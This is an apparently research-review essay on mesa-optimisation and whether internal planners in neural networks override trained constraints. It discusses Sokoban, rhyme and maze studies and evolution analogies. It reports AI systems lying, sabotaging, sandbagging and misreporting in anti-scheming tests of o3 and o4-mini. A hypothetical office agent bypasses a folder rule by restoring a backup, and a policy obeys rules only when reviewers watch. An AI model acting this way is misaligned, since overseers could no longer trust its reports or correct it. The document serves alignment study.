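Developers usually begin by training a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast amount of human writing. The writing is varied and its authors planned it, so training meets two of the conditions for producing an internal planner. But the model gets only one pass through its layers for each prediction.

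This kind of training also protects a model from the results of planning badly. Suppose the next words of a text are "an accountant", and the model predicts "a" because it hasn't thought ahead to the noun. Training penalises the prediction but then supplies the correct word, "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suggest that this reduces the pressure to plan. They expect more pressure from reinforcement learning on a model's own output, since a model that has written "a" must finish the sentence from there. Their experiments didn't test this hypothesis.

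Next, developers usually train the model to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) found that models with this further training generally scored higher on measures of planning than the versions without it. The same models were also better at rhyming, one of the test tasks, and planning scores rose and fell with rhyming ability. The training may therefore have improved the models' rhymes without giving them a more general ability to plan.

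Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, satisfies more of the conditions. The model works from its own output and can write thousands of words of reasoning before answering. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that most models would rely on heuristics because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it. Models that reason at length before answering use much more computation when they run, so this reason is now weaker.

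Training on long agent tasks should favour planning most strongly, because the tasks vary, the agent can keep notes, and some actions are hard to undo. If the office agent sends the auditor the wrong file, it can't get the file back, so training rewards thinking before sending. But an agent that starts from a language model already has many human strategies, and reinforcement learning may only make it better at choosing among them.

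In meta-learning, developers train a network on many tasks so that it learns how to learn new ones. The network can't store the answers in advance, which makes *N* very large. Hubinger and colleagues noted that recurrent networks, which take their own earlier results as input, had already learned optimisation algorithms through meta-learning. Recurrent networks that reason by repeating the same layers also avoid the limit a fixed number of layers places on search.

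These are predictions about training pressure, and research on networks' internals covers only some of them. The language model studies below tested short pieces of text, so they don't show what reinforcement learning on long tasks builds inside an agent, which matters most for the office agent.

### Planning in writing and planning inside the network

Maar and colleagues call a plan explicit if the model writes it out and implicit if it exists only in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The distinction matters because a language model can search in writing without having an internal search procedure. For example, it can list three ways to get the accounts to the auditor, note a problem with each and pick one, using the text as working memory.

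An explicit plan is also easier to study, because a supervisor can read it and an experimenter can edit it. If the network chooses between the three ways internally, the text may show only the chosen one and some of the reasons for it.

The two kinds of planning can work together. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which models were nudged towards a wrong answer and often wrote reasoning that justified it. Maar and colleagues interpret this as implicit planning, because a model must already represent the answer when it begins writing the justification. On this interpretation, the written reasoning is partly the product of an unstated plan.

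The risk of an override depends on how much an agent can plan without writing the plan down. To get around the folder rule by restoring a backup, the agent would need to plan several steps and know something about the file server. If its network can plan only a few words ahead without writing, the agent would probably have to work out the scheme in text, where a supervisor might notice it.

### A planner inside a Sokoban network

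The strongest evidence that networks plan internally comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish.

Two teams studied a recurrent network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. For every square of the board, it keeps a set of numbers that it can carry over from one move to the next. Before each move, it passes them through three layers three times. The training was model-free reinforcement learning, so the designers supplied rewards but no search procedure and no model of how the game works.

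The network behaves as if it plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which showing the network the opening position ten times before its first move raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7 per cent. The network also learned to give itself thinking time. It often paces in circles before it starts to move a box, according to *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues for the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR. The network loses 0.1 points for every step and earns 10 for finishing a level, so ten steps of pacing lose it 1 point and are worthwhile if they raise the chance of finishing by more than 10 percentage points.

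Elaborate heuristics could still produce this kind of behaviour, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside the network. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. One probe predicted whether the player would later step onto a given square, and from which side. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off that square, and in which direction.

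Both probes did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the network first formed a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. The routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps.

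A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the network's plan. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with the same choice for a box. They altered the activations to mark the short route as one that the player or box would never take, and to point towards the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success if the network solved the level by the long route.

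| What the researchers redirected | Success with the probes' directions, by layer | Success with random directions, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| The player's route | 94.6%, 90.1%, 98.8% | 33.7%, 29.8%, 27.8% |
| A box's route | 56.2%, 72.7%, 80.6% | 31.5%, 30.9%, 4.1% |

The network usually followed the altered plan, so the plan guides its moves. Bush and colleagues also examined saved copies of the network from early in training. The copies that represented future moves well were the ones that solved more levels when given extra time, which suggests that the two abilities developed together.

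### How the Sokoban network searches

Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the search procedure from the network's parameters. The network has only about 1.28 million, roughly a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Its internal state has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will move from there in a certain direction.

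The search runs in steps:

1. The network marks the first few squares of possible routes next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. It extends each route by a square or so at a time, going straight on where it can and turning where it can't.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a route that has hit a dead end and erase it as far as the last junction, where another route can then grow.
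4. When two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, the researchers stopped them from carrying information from one move to the next. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Disrupting a random 37 of the path channels still caused a fall of 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

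The network was trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and on much larger ones, long routes tended to fade before they were complete. The researchers also improved the search by making the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, which let the network solve a 40 by 40 level. A lookup table of memorised positions couldn't be extended to larger boards in this way. Four other networks trained from different starting points had the same main components.

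Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser with a goal of its own, and they present it as the first clear example of one that acts in an environment. The network generates candidate routes, scores them and keeps the best, which fits the definition well. The case for an explicit objective is weaker, because the scores are just the activations of the path channels, and the ICLR slides describe them only as "sort of a value function".

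They also differ from the training objective. Training penalised the network for every step, so a longer route should score lower, but the path channels don't represent length. The network normally takes short routes only because the search completes them first. The researchers confirmed this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes that each lacked two squares. It chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one.

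This is a small, harmless case of an internal objective that differs from the training objective. On an ordinary level, an observer would have concluded that the network had an objective of saving steps. Its preference for the short route came from the speed of the search, and it disappeared when the researchers removed that route's head start.

The Sokoban network fits the 2019 predictions quite well. It trained on 900,000 different levels, it has memory, and it can repeat a computation. But its designers chose an architecture that suits grids, and the rules of the game never change. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a similar network that plays a simple version of Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban network with a different design, a ResNet. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

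### Looking ahead in chess and learning from examples

In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found evidence that a trained chess network had learned to look ahead, but Bush and colleagues point out that this work didn't investigate a wider capacity to plan. A network could look ahead by working out the likely reply to an obvious move, without comparing several lines of play and choosing the best.

Another line of research looks for optimisation in the way language models learn from examples in their input. Suppose the input contains two examples in which *x* = 1 gives *y* = 2 and *x* = 2 gives *y* = 4, and then asks what *x* = 3 gives. One way to answer is to assume that *y* = *wx* and adjust *w* by gradient descent. Each step replaces *w* with

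*w* − 0.1 × Σ(*wx* − *y*)*x*,

where the sum runs over the examples and 0.1 is the step size. Starting from 0, *w* becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it keeps approaching the correct value of 2. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers carry out a computation like this internally, although their parameters stay fixed while they do it.

If so, the transformer literally contains a learned optimiser, since it reduces an error that depends on the examples. But it searches for a number that fits some data, not for a course of action. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise object that fitting a line in this way isn't agent behaviour. The result does show that a fixed network can run an optimisation procedure on new data, which removes one reason to doubt that trained planners are possible.

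### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, chose a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it. In the main example, as described by Maar and colleagues, the model was given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote about a powerful habit instead. When they inserted activity representing "green", the model often ended its line with that word, although it didn't rhyme.

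The planned word also affected the rest of the line, because the comparison with a rabbit needs "like a" before "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen call this backward planning, in which the model works back from the planned word to the words that lead up to it. Forward planning requires only an internal representation that later causes the planned word to appear. They count a model as planning only if it does both.

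Four studies from 2026 tested whether other models do the same.

Maar and colleagues examined 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. To make a model change its rhyme, they took its average activations for lines with one rhyme, subtracted those for lines with another, and added the difference at a single point near the end of the first line. One model followed a line ending in "wing" with a line ending in "sing". After this change, it instead wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In nearly all the models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original rhyme did without the change.

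Researchers tested backward planning by deleting the first line of a rhyming couplet and the last word of the second, then asking the model to complete the remaining line. All 23 models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the wording of the line must have been leading towards it. The method also worked on answers to questions, where steering a model from "eye" towards "heart" made it write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun.

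Hanna and Ameisen were more cautious after studying the Qwen-3 family. Models had to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on a noun they haven't yet written. The two smallest models always chose "a". The model with 14 billion parameters correctly chose "an" more than 80 per cent of the time. It had features representing "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article, and switching off such features made "an" less likely. In another task, smaller models worked out the right number but chose a verb that didn't match it, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

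In couplets, the larger Qwen models planned forward but hardly backward. Changing the 14-billion-parameter model's internal representation of the rhyme made it use the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for its normal rhymes. But the words it wrote before the new rhyme made that rhyme no easier to reach than its original words did. It mostly began the second line without preparing for the rhyme, then drew on the first line as the end approached.

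The two teams therefore disagree about backward planning, even though both tested Qwen-3 models. Their methods may explain part of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen changed rhyme features that they had identified with a set of rules, and they say these rules miss many such features. An average difference in activations could capture more of the plan. The wording of a line can also favour a rhyme slightly more than chance even if the model didn't plan the line around it.

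Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that some apparent evidence for planning is misleading. In the largest models of three families, their probes could predict the rhyme of a couplet's second line from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts (95 per cent confidence interval, 48 to 78 per cent). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect. These two models kept drawing on the rhyming word in the first line as they wrote the second, and did not use the information at the line break.

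Studies that only read a model's activations can't distinguish planning from predictable output. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) measured how well activations in two language models predicted upcoming text as the models generated random samples. Predictions were much worse for text further ahead, which fits the view that these models plan only a short way ahead. But Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could also predict the future output of a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which doesn't need to plan.

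These models also use different mechanisms to plan in different tasks. In one model, Maar and colleagues traced most of the rhyme's influence to two attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. The heads that carried rhymes did little when the model answered questions. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing an article and completing a couplet. These results are close to the messy stack of heuristics predicted in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, and they are evidence against a single general-purpose search in models of this size. The leading agents of 2026 are far more capable, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with scale, so the results may not hold for those agents.

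### What these planners pursue

Ruthenis's argument needs a planner that can take almost any goal, including one it inferred from the agent's own heuristics. None of the planners found so far comes close to this.

| Network | Does it have an objective of its own? | Could it be given another goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Yes, to connect boxes to targets | Only within the game. It can follow a different route or handle extra boxes, but its search starts from boxes and targets |
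| Chess network | Not shown. The study found look-ahead, which could serve a stored preference for good moves | Not shown |
| Transformer learning from examples | Yes, but only to fit the examples | It can fit other examples, but it has no goals about the world |
| Language models writing rhymes or answers | Only a temporary one, such as ending a line with "rabbit" | Yes, another word or rhyme, and sometimes the model adapts the line to suit |

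The language models have the most flexible targets and the weakest search, while the Sokoban network has a real search procedure tied to one kind of target. An agent that combined flexible targets with real search would be much more like the planner in Ruthenis's model. Training on long agent tasks might favour this combination, but these studies don't show that it exists.

These studies also don't test a planner against a trained constraint. The closest example in Sokoban is the 1-point penalty for pushing a box off a target. If a level can be solved only by doing this, finishing it still earns 10 points, so a network that incurs the penalty is doing what training rewarded. To study an override, an experimenter would have to forbid an action that never increased the reward in training and then make it useful. Inserting "green" made the model break the rhyme, but this isn't a test either,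 because the researchers chose the target and imposed it on the model.

The Sokoban network shows how a constraint could work inside a planner. Its negative numbers at walls remove blocked routes during the search, long before the player reaches the wall. When Taufeeque and colleagues made these numbers positive at one wall, the network planned a route straight through it. If the office agent represented private folders as the Sokoban network represents walls, it would drop any plan that involved opening one, however close the deadline. The search would then continue through the remaining plans, which would include restoring the backup unless the agent had learned to mark that as a wall too.

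## What human and animal minds show

Human beings have something close to a strong planner combined with a trained constraint that it might override. None of the networks in the previous section had both. Natural selection gave human beings fears, appetites and attachments, as well as brains that can plan years ahead. Those who expect planners to override their constraints therefore cite human beings as evidence, as do those who don't expect this.

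### Two readings of contraception

The pessimistic reading comes mainly from Yudkowsky. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished draft by a critic, sets it out. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. In the ancestral environment, a desire for sex helped genes do this well enough, so people came to value sex for its own sake. When they became clever enough to make contraceptives, they could satisfy the desire without having children. Similarly, a language model might come to value something that merely coincided with good scores in training, and pursue it in ways its developers never wanted.

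Contraception is an awkward example of an override, though. A couple who use it are still following the inherited sex drive, and their planning helps them do so. They prevent only reproduction, the outcome that led selection to favour the drive. This is closer to goal misgeneralisation, because the heuristic still guides their behaviour. Someone who books treatment for a phobia is a better example, because they use planning to weaken a reaction they still have.

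Some writers also reject the claim that evolution failed. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes the usual account of contraception and concludes that, if the analogy holds, AIs should be more likely to do what training selected them for. In *Evolution Solved Alignment*, Jacob Cannell argues that human intelligence has been enormously successful by evolution's measure. If intelligence usually worked against reproduction, he would expect to find traces of clever species that died out, such as ruined elephant cities.

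Zvi Mowshowitz is less impressed by the record so far. His *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* points out that selection kept culture in check better when culture changed slowly. Monastic communities stayed small because they had few children, but far more people now live in cultures with low birth rates. A large population is also weak evidence about individual planners, since a species can thrive while many of its members plan to avoid the outcome that selection favoured.

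### Pope's objection to the analogy

Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human evolution is a poor guide to AI training. An animal's brain learns throughout its life, but natural selection changes only genes, and in most species everything the brain learned is lost at death. Pope assumes two brain updates a second and a generation of 20 years, so the brain updates about 1.2 billion times for each small change in the genes. Culture then allowed people to pass on some of what they had learned. Even if they passed on only one part in 10,000, knowledge would have built up about 100,000 times faster than before.

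On this account, human abilities increased suddenly because culture removed a bottleneck that AI training doesn't have. Gradient descent adjusts the whole network directly and keeps the result of every step. Pope says that to get a sudden increase for the same reason, developers would have to deliberately create an inner optimiser whose objective ignored human values, give it about a billion times the optimisation power of the outer process, and leave it unsupervised.

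Pope also argues that each person today has a new brain, which learned its values from birth in a world with contraceptives and cheap sugar. Comparing people today with their ancestors is therefore like comparing two networks trained on different data. Goal misgeneralisation concerns one network that learns in one setting and then acts in another, as an ancestral human would if moved to the modern world.

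Mowshowitz replies that Pope's conditions for a leap are too strict. He says an inner optimiser could arise by accident and would need only to outpace the outer process, and that supervision could exist but be inadequate. He also finds the point about new brains unsettling, because it makes values depend heavily on the details of each round of training. He argues that if people had turned out to plan mainly for genetic fitness, everyone would have taken this as good news about AI, so the opposite result must be at least slightly bad news.

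Pope answers this last point with an argument about probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that optimisation processes generally tend to produce sudden leaps. If the human leap was certain given such a tendency and had only a 10 per cent chance without it, observing the leap should raise their estimate to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 81 per cent. But if culture would have caused the leap anyway, the leap was nearly certain either way, and the estimate stays at about 30 per cent.

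This is a good answer if Pope has the history right. One commenter accepted his history but still expected AI systems to get a boost of their own once they understood enough to tell good ideas from bad ones in everything they had read. On the question of overrides, the human case mainly shows that a process that selects only for results can produce planners that pursue goals other than those results.

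Evolution and gradient descent also differ in what they can easily build. The unfinished draft points out that a gene can act repeatedly during a lifetime, so a single mutation can add a structure that repeats an operation, as a search does. Gradient descent has no such shortcut within a single pass of a plain transformer, because of the depth limit described earlier.

Pope thinks learning within one lifetime is a better guide to AI than evolution. Psychologists have studied how planning interacts with older responses within a lifetime.

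### A reflex that cuts planning short

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen. Each box had two exits, and each move won or lost a fixed sum of money. After learning the layout, the volunteers had to find the most profitable route of two to eight moves. With eight moves there were 2⁸ = 256 routes, far too many for most people to check.

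A few moves carried a large loss but could lead to a gain of 140 pence. The loss was 70 pence for one group, 100 for another and 140 for the rest. The 140-pence group always had an equally good route that avoided the loss. In the other two groups, people who avoided the loss could end up with less money, since someone who loses 70 pence to reach a gain of 140 finishes 70 pence ahead.

The researchers fitted several models to the volunteers' choices. In the most important one, a person values a move at

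payoff now + (1 − γ) × value of the best continuation,

where γ is the chance that they stop thinking ahead at that point. The model has one γ for large losses and another for all other moves. Suppose one route loses 70 pence and then gains 140, while a safe route gains 20. If γ is 0.2 after the loss, the first route is worth −70 + 0.8 × 140 = 42, so the person prefers it. If γ is 0.5, the same route is worth 0 and the safe route looks better.

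Volunteers were more likely to stop thinking ahead after a large loss than after other moves. This held for 14 of the 15 people in the 70-pence group, 12 of the 16 in the 100-pence group and 14 of the 15 in the 140-pence group. The tendency was no weaker in the groups where it lost people money. Huys and colleagues therefore call it Pavlovian, meaning an automatic reaction to something good or bad, whether or not the reaction helps. They compare it to the behaviour of pigeons that peck at a light because it signals food, and keep pecking even when every peck cancels the food.

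Here an automatic response limits the planner from within. The volunteers also gave losses about 1.4 times as much weight as equal gains, but this didn't explain why they stopped. A large enough gain can make up for the extra weight on a loss, but a planner that stops never evaluates what comes next, so stopping is more like a wall in the Sokoban network.

The reflex didn't always apply. In a three-move problem, volunteers in the 70-pence group accepted the loss and collected the gain. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain. This suggests that people rely on reflexes when planning becomes hard, but Huys and colleagues showed that a fixed chance of stopping could produce the same pattern with these payoffs.

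The reflex also had no effect on routes without a large loss. In the 140-pence group, volunteers reliably took the equally good route that avoided the large loss. That was harmless in this game, but a planner can find a plan that doesn't trigger a constraint in the same way.

### How habit and planning share control

Animal researchers test for planning by making a reward worthless. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then lets it eat its fill. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it no longer delivers food. A rat that pressed to get food should now press less, while a rat acting from habit should carry on. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) cites such tests as evidence that animals can choose actions for their likely outcomes as well as from habit.

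Telling the office agent that a private folder holds only sales figures would be a test of the same kind, and the result might depend on how much training the agent has had. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), describes behaviour shifting gradually from goal-directed to habitual as training continues. If AI agents are similar, an agent could keep following a heavily trained rule after the rule no longer serves its purpose.

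Daw and colleagues measured the balance in people. Seventeen volunteers each played 201 rounds of a two-stage game. They first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own second stage 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise to the other symbol's. In the second stage they chose again, for a chance to win money. The chances of winning changed slowly, so the volunteers had to keep learning.

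The informative rounds were those in which a symbol led to the unusual second stage and the volunteer won. Habit favours choosing the same symbol again, because it came before a win. A planner should switch, because the other symbol is more likely to lead back to the winning stage. The volunteers' choices showed both influences. In the model that fitted best, the value of a choice was

*w* × planned value + (1 − *w*) × habitual value,

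and the median *w* was 0.39, so habit had 61 per cent of the weight. With that weighting, when the two disagree, planning prevails only if its preference is more than 0.61/0.39, or about 1.6, times as strong as habit's.

Brain scans suggested that habit and planning aren't cleanly separate. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, reflected both, in proportions that matched those in the volunteers' choices. Daw and colleagues had expected it to reflect habitual values alone. The result fits shard theory, which treats planning and heuristics as parts of one process, better than it fits the idea of a separate planner that takes over.

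The 61 per cent doesn't measure how much people rely on habit in general. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) used simulations to show that planning doesn't improve results in this game, so the volunteers had little to gain from the extra effort. Kuperwajs and colleagues add that researchers can mistake complicated habits for planning, and planning based on wrong assumptions about the game for habit.

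Their review also describes two ways habit and planning may support each other. A person may plan a few steps ahead and then use habitual values to judge where those steps would leave them, so even a careful plan rests partly on habit. Imagined outcomes may also shape habits, as real ones do. If so, someone who repeatedly thinks through why a rule doesn't apply could weaken the habit of following it without ever breaking it.

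*Models of morality* (2013) applies the same distinction between habit and planning to harming others. Habit makes pushing someone feel wrong because pushing people has turned out badly before, whereas a planner judges a push by what it would lead to now. The planner is right to approve a push that would save someone from a falling rock, but it could also approve one for a much worse reason. In people, habit may still discourage the harmful push.

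### A learner steered throughout life

In these experiments the reflexes and habits constrained the planner, but people can also plan to change their own reactions. Byrnes (2020) covers this in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*. He thinks the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns about the world and makes plans, while older circuits beneath it respond to what happens and send signals that give it new goals. When someone tries a new food and loves it, these circuits give them the goal of eating it again, and they may then work out an elaborate plan to find a shop that sells it.

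The steering continues throughout life, so an inherited response can return after a plan has overridden it. A dieter who decides to skip lunch will be hungry again by three o'clock. Nothing renews the office agent's folder rule in this way if developers fix the agent's parameters after training.

People can also learn to manage how the older circuits steer them. Someone who refuses to try a drug for fear of addiction is preventing those circuits from instilling an unwanted goal. Byrnes describes nearly every productivity trick as a way of manipulating one's own future signals. Similarly, a patient with a phobia can't delete the fear but can arrange experiences that weaken it. This slow, indirect process is usually the closest people come to removing a heuristic.

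Avoiding the drug works because just thinking about it doesn't create the craving. Byrnes suggests that an AI might be easier to steer if the signals also responded to what it was imagining. The signals would then correct the office agent as soon as it considered restoring the backup, before it learned how useful that was.

A commenter argued that a steered AI with the wrong goals would want to remove the steering as soon as possible, so it might make a clumsy attempt while it was still weak. Byrnes hoped so, but he thought the AI might not understand the steering until it was skilled enough to plan around it. He also asked whether the commenter would eat a wonderful cake containing a tiny robot that would replace any feeling of emptiness with deep fulfilment, and the commenter said no.

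Byrnes would alter his brain, if necessary, to keep finding it fulfilling to make the world better, but he wouldn't mind if he stopped liking chocolate. He wasn't sure what separates the two. This suggests that a planner may protect some of its inherited or learned values but not others, so developers would need to know whether it would protect a given constraint.

### How far the comparison reaches

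Humans are strong evidence against the claim that any planner able to understand its heuristics must eventually get rid of them. People can learn why they fear heights and still fear them for life. But much of the stability of human drives may come from people's inability to edit their brains at will. An AI agent with access to its own training data could remove in an afternoon the kind of heuristic that a person might spend months in therapy trying to weaken.

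The experiments also do not show how often an AI would override its constraints. The volunteers' reflexes concerned small sums of money, and nobody had trained the volunteers to obey a rule against their own interests. The 39 per cent weight on planning comes from 17 people playing one game, and does not show how much weight a language model gives to planning.

AI developers also have advantages that evolution lacked. They can decide what a constraint should protect, test thousands of copies of an agent in situations chosen to tempt it, and retrain it when it fails. The pruning experiment suggests one test. Developers could raise the reward for breaking a rule while keeping the rule and the plan the same. If violations increase steadily with the reward, the constraint is probably acting as a penalty. If violations stay rare at every reward level, the constraint may be blocking the plan before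 the agent considers what it would gain. Developers should then look at plans that don't trigger the constraint.

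## Experiments on whether trained constraints hold in novel situations

Researchers can train an AI agent, change one feature of its situation and count how often it still does what they intended, which they can't do with human evolution. The first such experiments used small game-playing agents, which had learned goals but no constraints that conflicted with them. Later ones gave language models tasks that conflicted with rules, though in several cases the models first saw the rule during the task, not in training.

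### Game agents that kept their skill

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. One agent played CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was at the far right of every training level, and only the coin earned a reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

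An agent heading for the far right will often pick up a coin by accident, so its raw score is misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, a baseline agent got the coin 55.5 per cent of the time and the trained agent 59.1 per cent. The small difference may be only because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

A little variety in training helped a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably if just 2 per cent of their training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But the researchers knew which two features to separate, whereas a company training an office agent may not know that its agent responds to padlock icons.

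In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned the colour and not the shape.

These agents weren't obviously planning. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave high values to positions at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept moving right. A planner searching for the positions its critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

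The CoinRun results show that an agent can keep its skill and pursue the wrong goal without help from a planner. They don't show an override, because the agent had learned to avoid obstacles but had no constraint that conflicted with its goal.

### A maze network with two goals

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these networks in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Each maze had a fork where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes.

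The network's choice between the cheese and the corner depended on the maze's layout. A statistical model predicted the choice correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". It used the distance between the cheese and the corner, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps, so the network was responding partly to how close the cheese looked and not only to how quickly it could get there.

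Mini and colleagues found 11 channels inside the network that track the cheese. When they replaced the activations in these channels with ones from a maze with the cheese in a different place, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. Activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed the move in only 11 per cent. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768, often sent the network towards a chosen part of the maze, though this worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner.

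Shard theory, which Turner helped to develop before co-writing this study, predicts this behaviour, in which two learned influences compete and the situation affects which one wins. But the network has 15 convolutional layers and no loop, so it would have difficulty running a search. The study shows that learned influences can share control of a network that probably can't plan, but it doesn't show whether they would still share control of one that can.

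### The same questions under another label

A language model can also fail in a new setting without losing any ability. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models to fail in this way. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answers correctly when a question is labelled A and refuses when it is labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. After training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

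The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions labelled A. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent. Its accuracy on otherwise identical questions labelled B fell from 40 per cent to zero, because training had shifted the model towards Alice, who refuses questions with that label.

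Barzdukas and colleagues describe the model as a mixture of policies, each of which is a complete way of responding. Policy *i* has a weight

*w*ᵢ = exp(*η*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*η*ⱼ),

where training adjusts the numbers *η*. If *r*ᵢ is the average reward that policy *i* earns in training and *r̄* is the average for the whole mixture, gradient ascent changes *η*ᵢ at the rate

*w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*).

Policies that earn less than the maximum reward eventually disappear. When several earn the maximum, the ones that started with more weight grow faster.

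Suppose the office agent starts with a weight of 0.3 on keeping the folder rule only where reviewers are watching, 0.2 on keeping it everywhere and 0.5 on ignoring it. Reviewers watch every training case, so the first two policies earn 1 and the third earns 0, for an average of 0.5. The *η* of the first policy then rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and that of the second at only 0.10. The first policy starts out 1.5 times as common as the second, and gradient ascent increases that ratio throughout training, even though both earn the same reward in every case and an observer of those cases would have no reason to change the odds between them.

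Retraining may not correct such a model beyond the cases it is retrained on. In another experiment, where the labels were years, training on questions labelled 2025 improved the model's answers for that year, but it still underperformed on 2026 and 2027. Training on 2026 did not improve its answers for 2027.

Barzdukas and colleagues built the failures in and don't claim that ordinary training produces similar ones. Their experiments show that training could select a policy that follows a constraint in every training case but lacks it elsewhere. The constraint could then fail in a novel situation without a planner overriding it.

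### Training against covert action

In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Hobbhahn (2025) describes an attempt by Apollo Research and OpenAI to train a broad constraint against covert action into two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Covert action includes lying, hiding what the model has done and strategically leaving out important information.

The researchers wrote a short set of principles, including bans on lying and deception and a warning against rationalising. They showed the models these principles during training tasks and kept only the responses in which the model both behaved well and reasoned about the principles. They then trained the models to give the same responses without seeing the principles. Finally, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded good actions and ignored the reasoning, because grading the reasoning could teach a model to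 write whatever scores well.

The model could finish each training task only by covertly breaking a rule. The researchers mixed in nearly identical tasks that it could finish honestly, so refusing everything wouldn't earn full marks. They then tested the models in 26 unfamiliar environments that offered opportunities for sabotage, deliberate underperformance, cheating and misreporting.

The rate of covert action fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. Staff read the model's reasoning and counted only clear intentions to deceive. Hobbhahn thought a looser count might double the figures.

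This is good evidence that a constraint can carry over from narrow training to quite different tasks. In some of the remaining failures, the model reasoned as if it had never seen the principles, so the constraint may not have been active. In others, it cited a principle against lying and lied anyway. In rare cases, it invented a principle under which it should lie.

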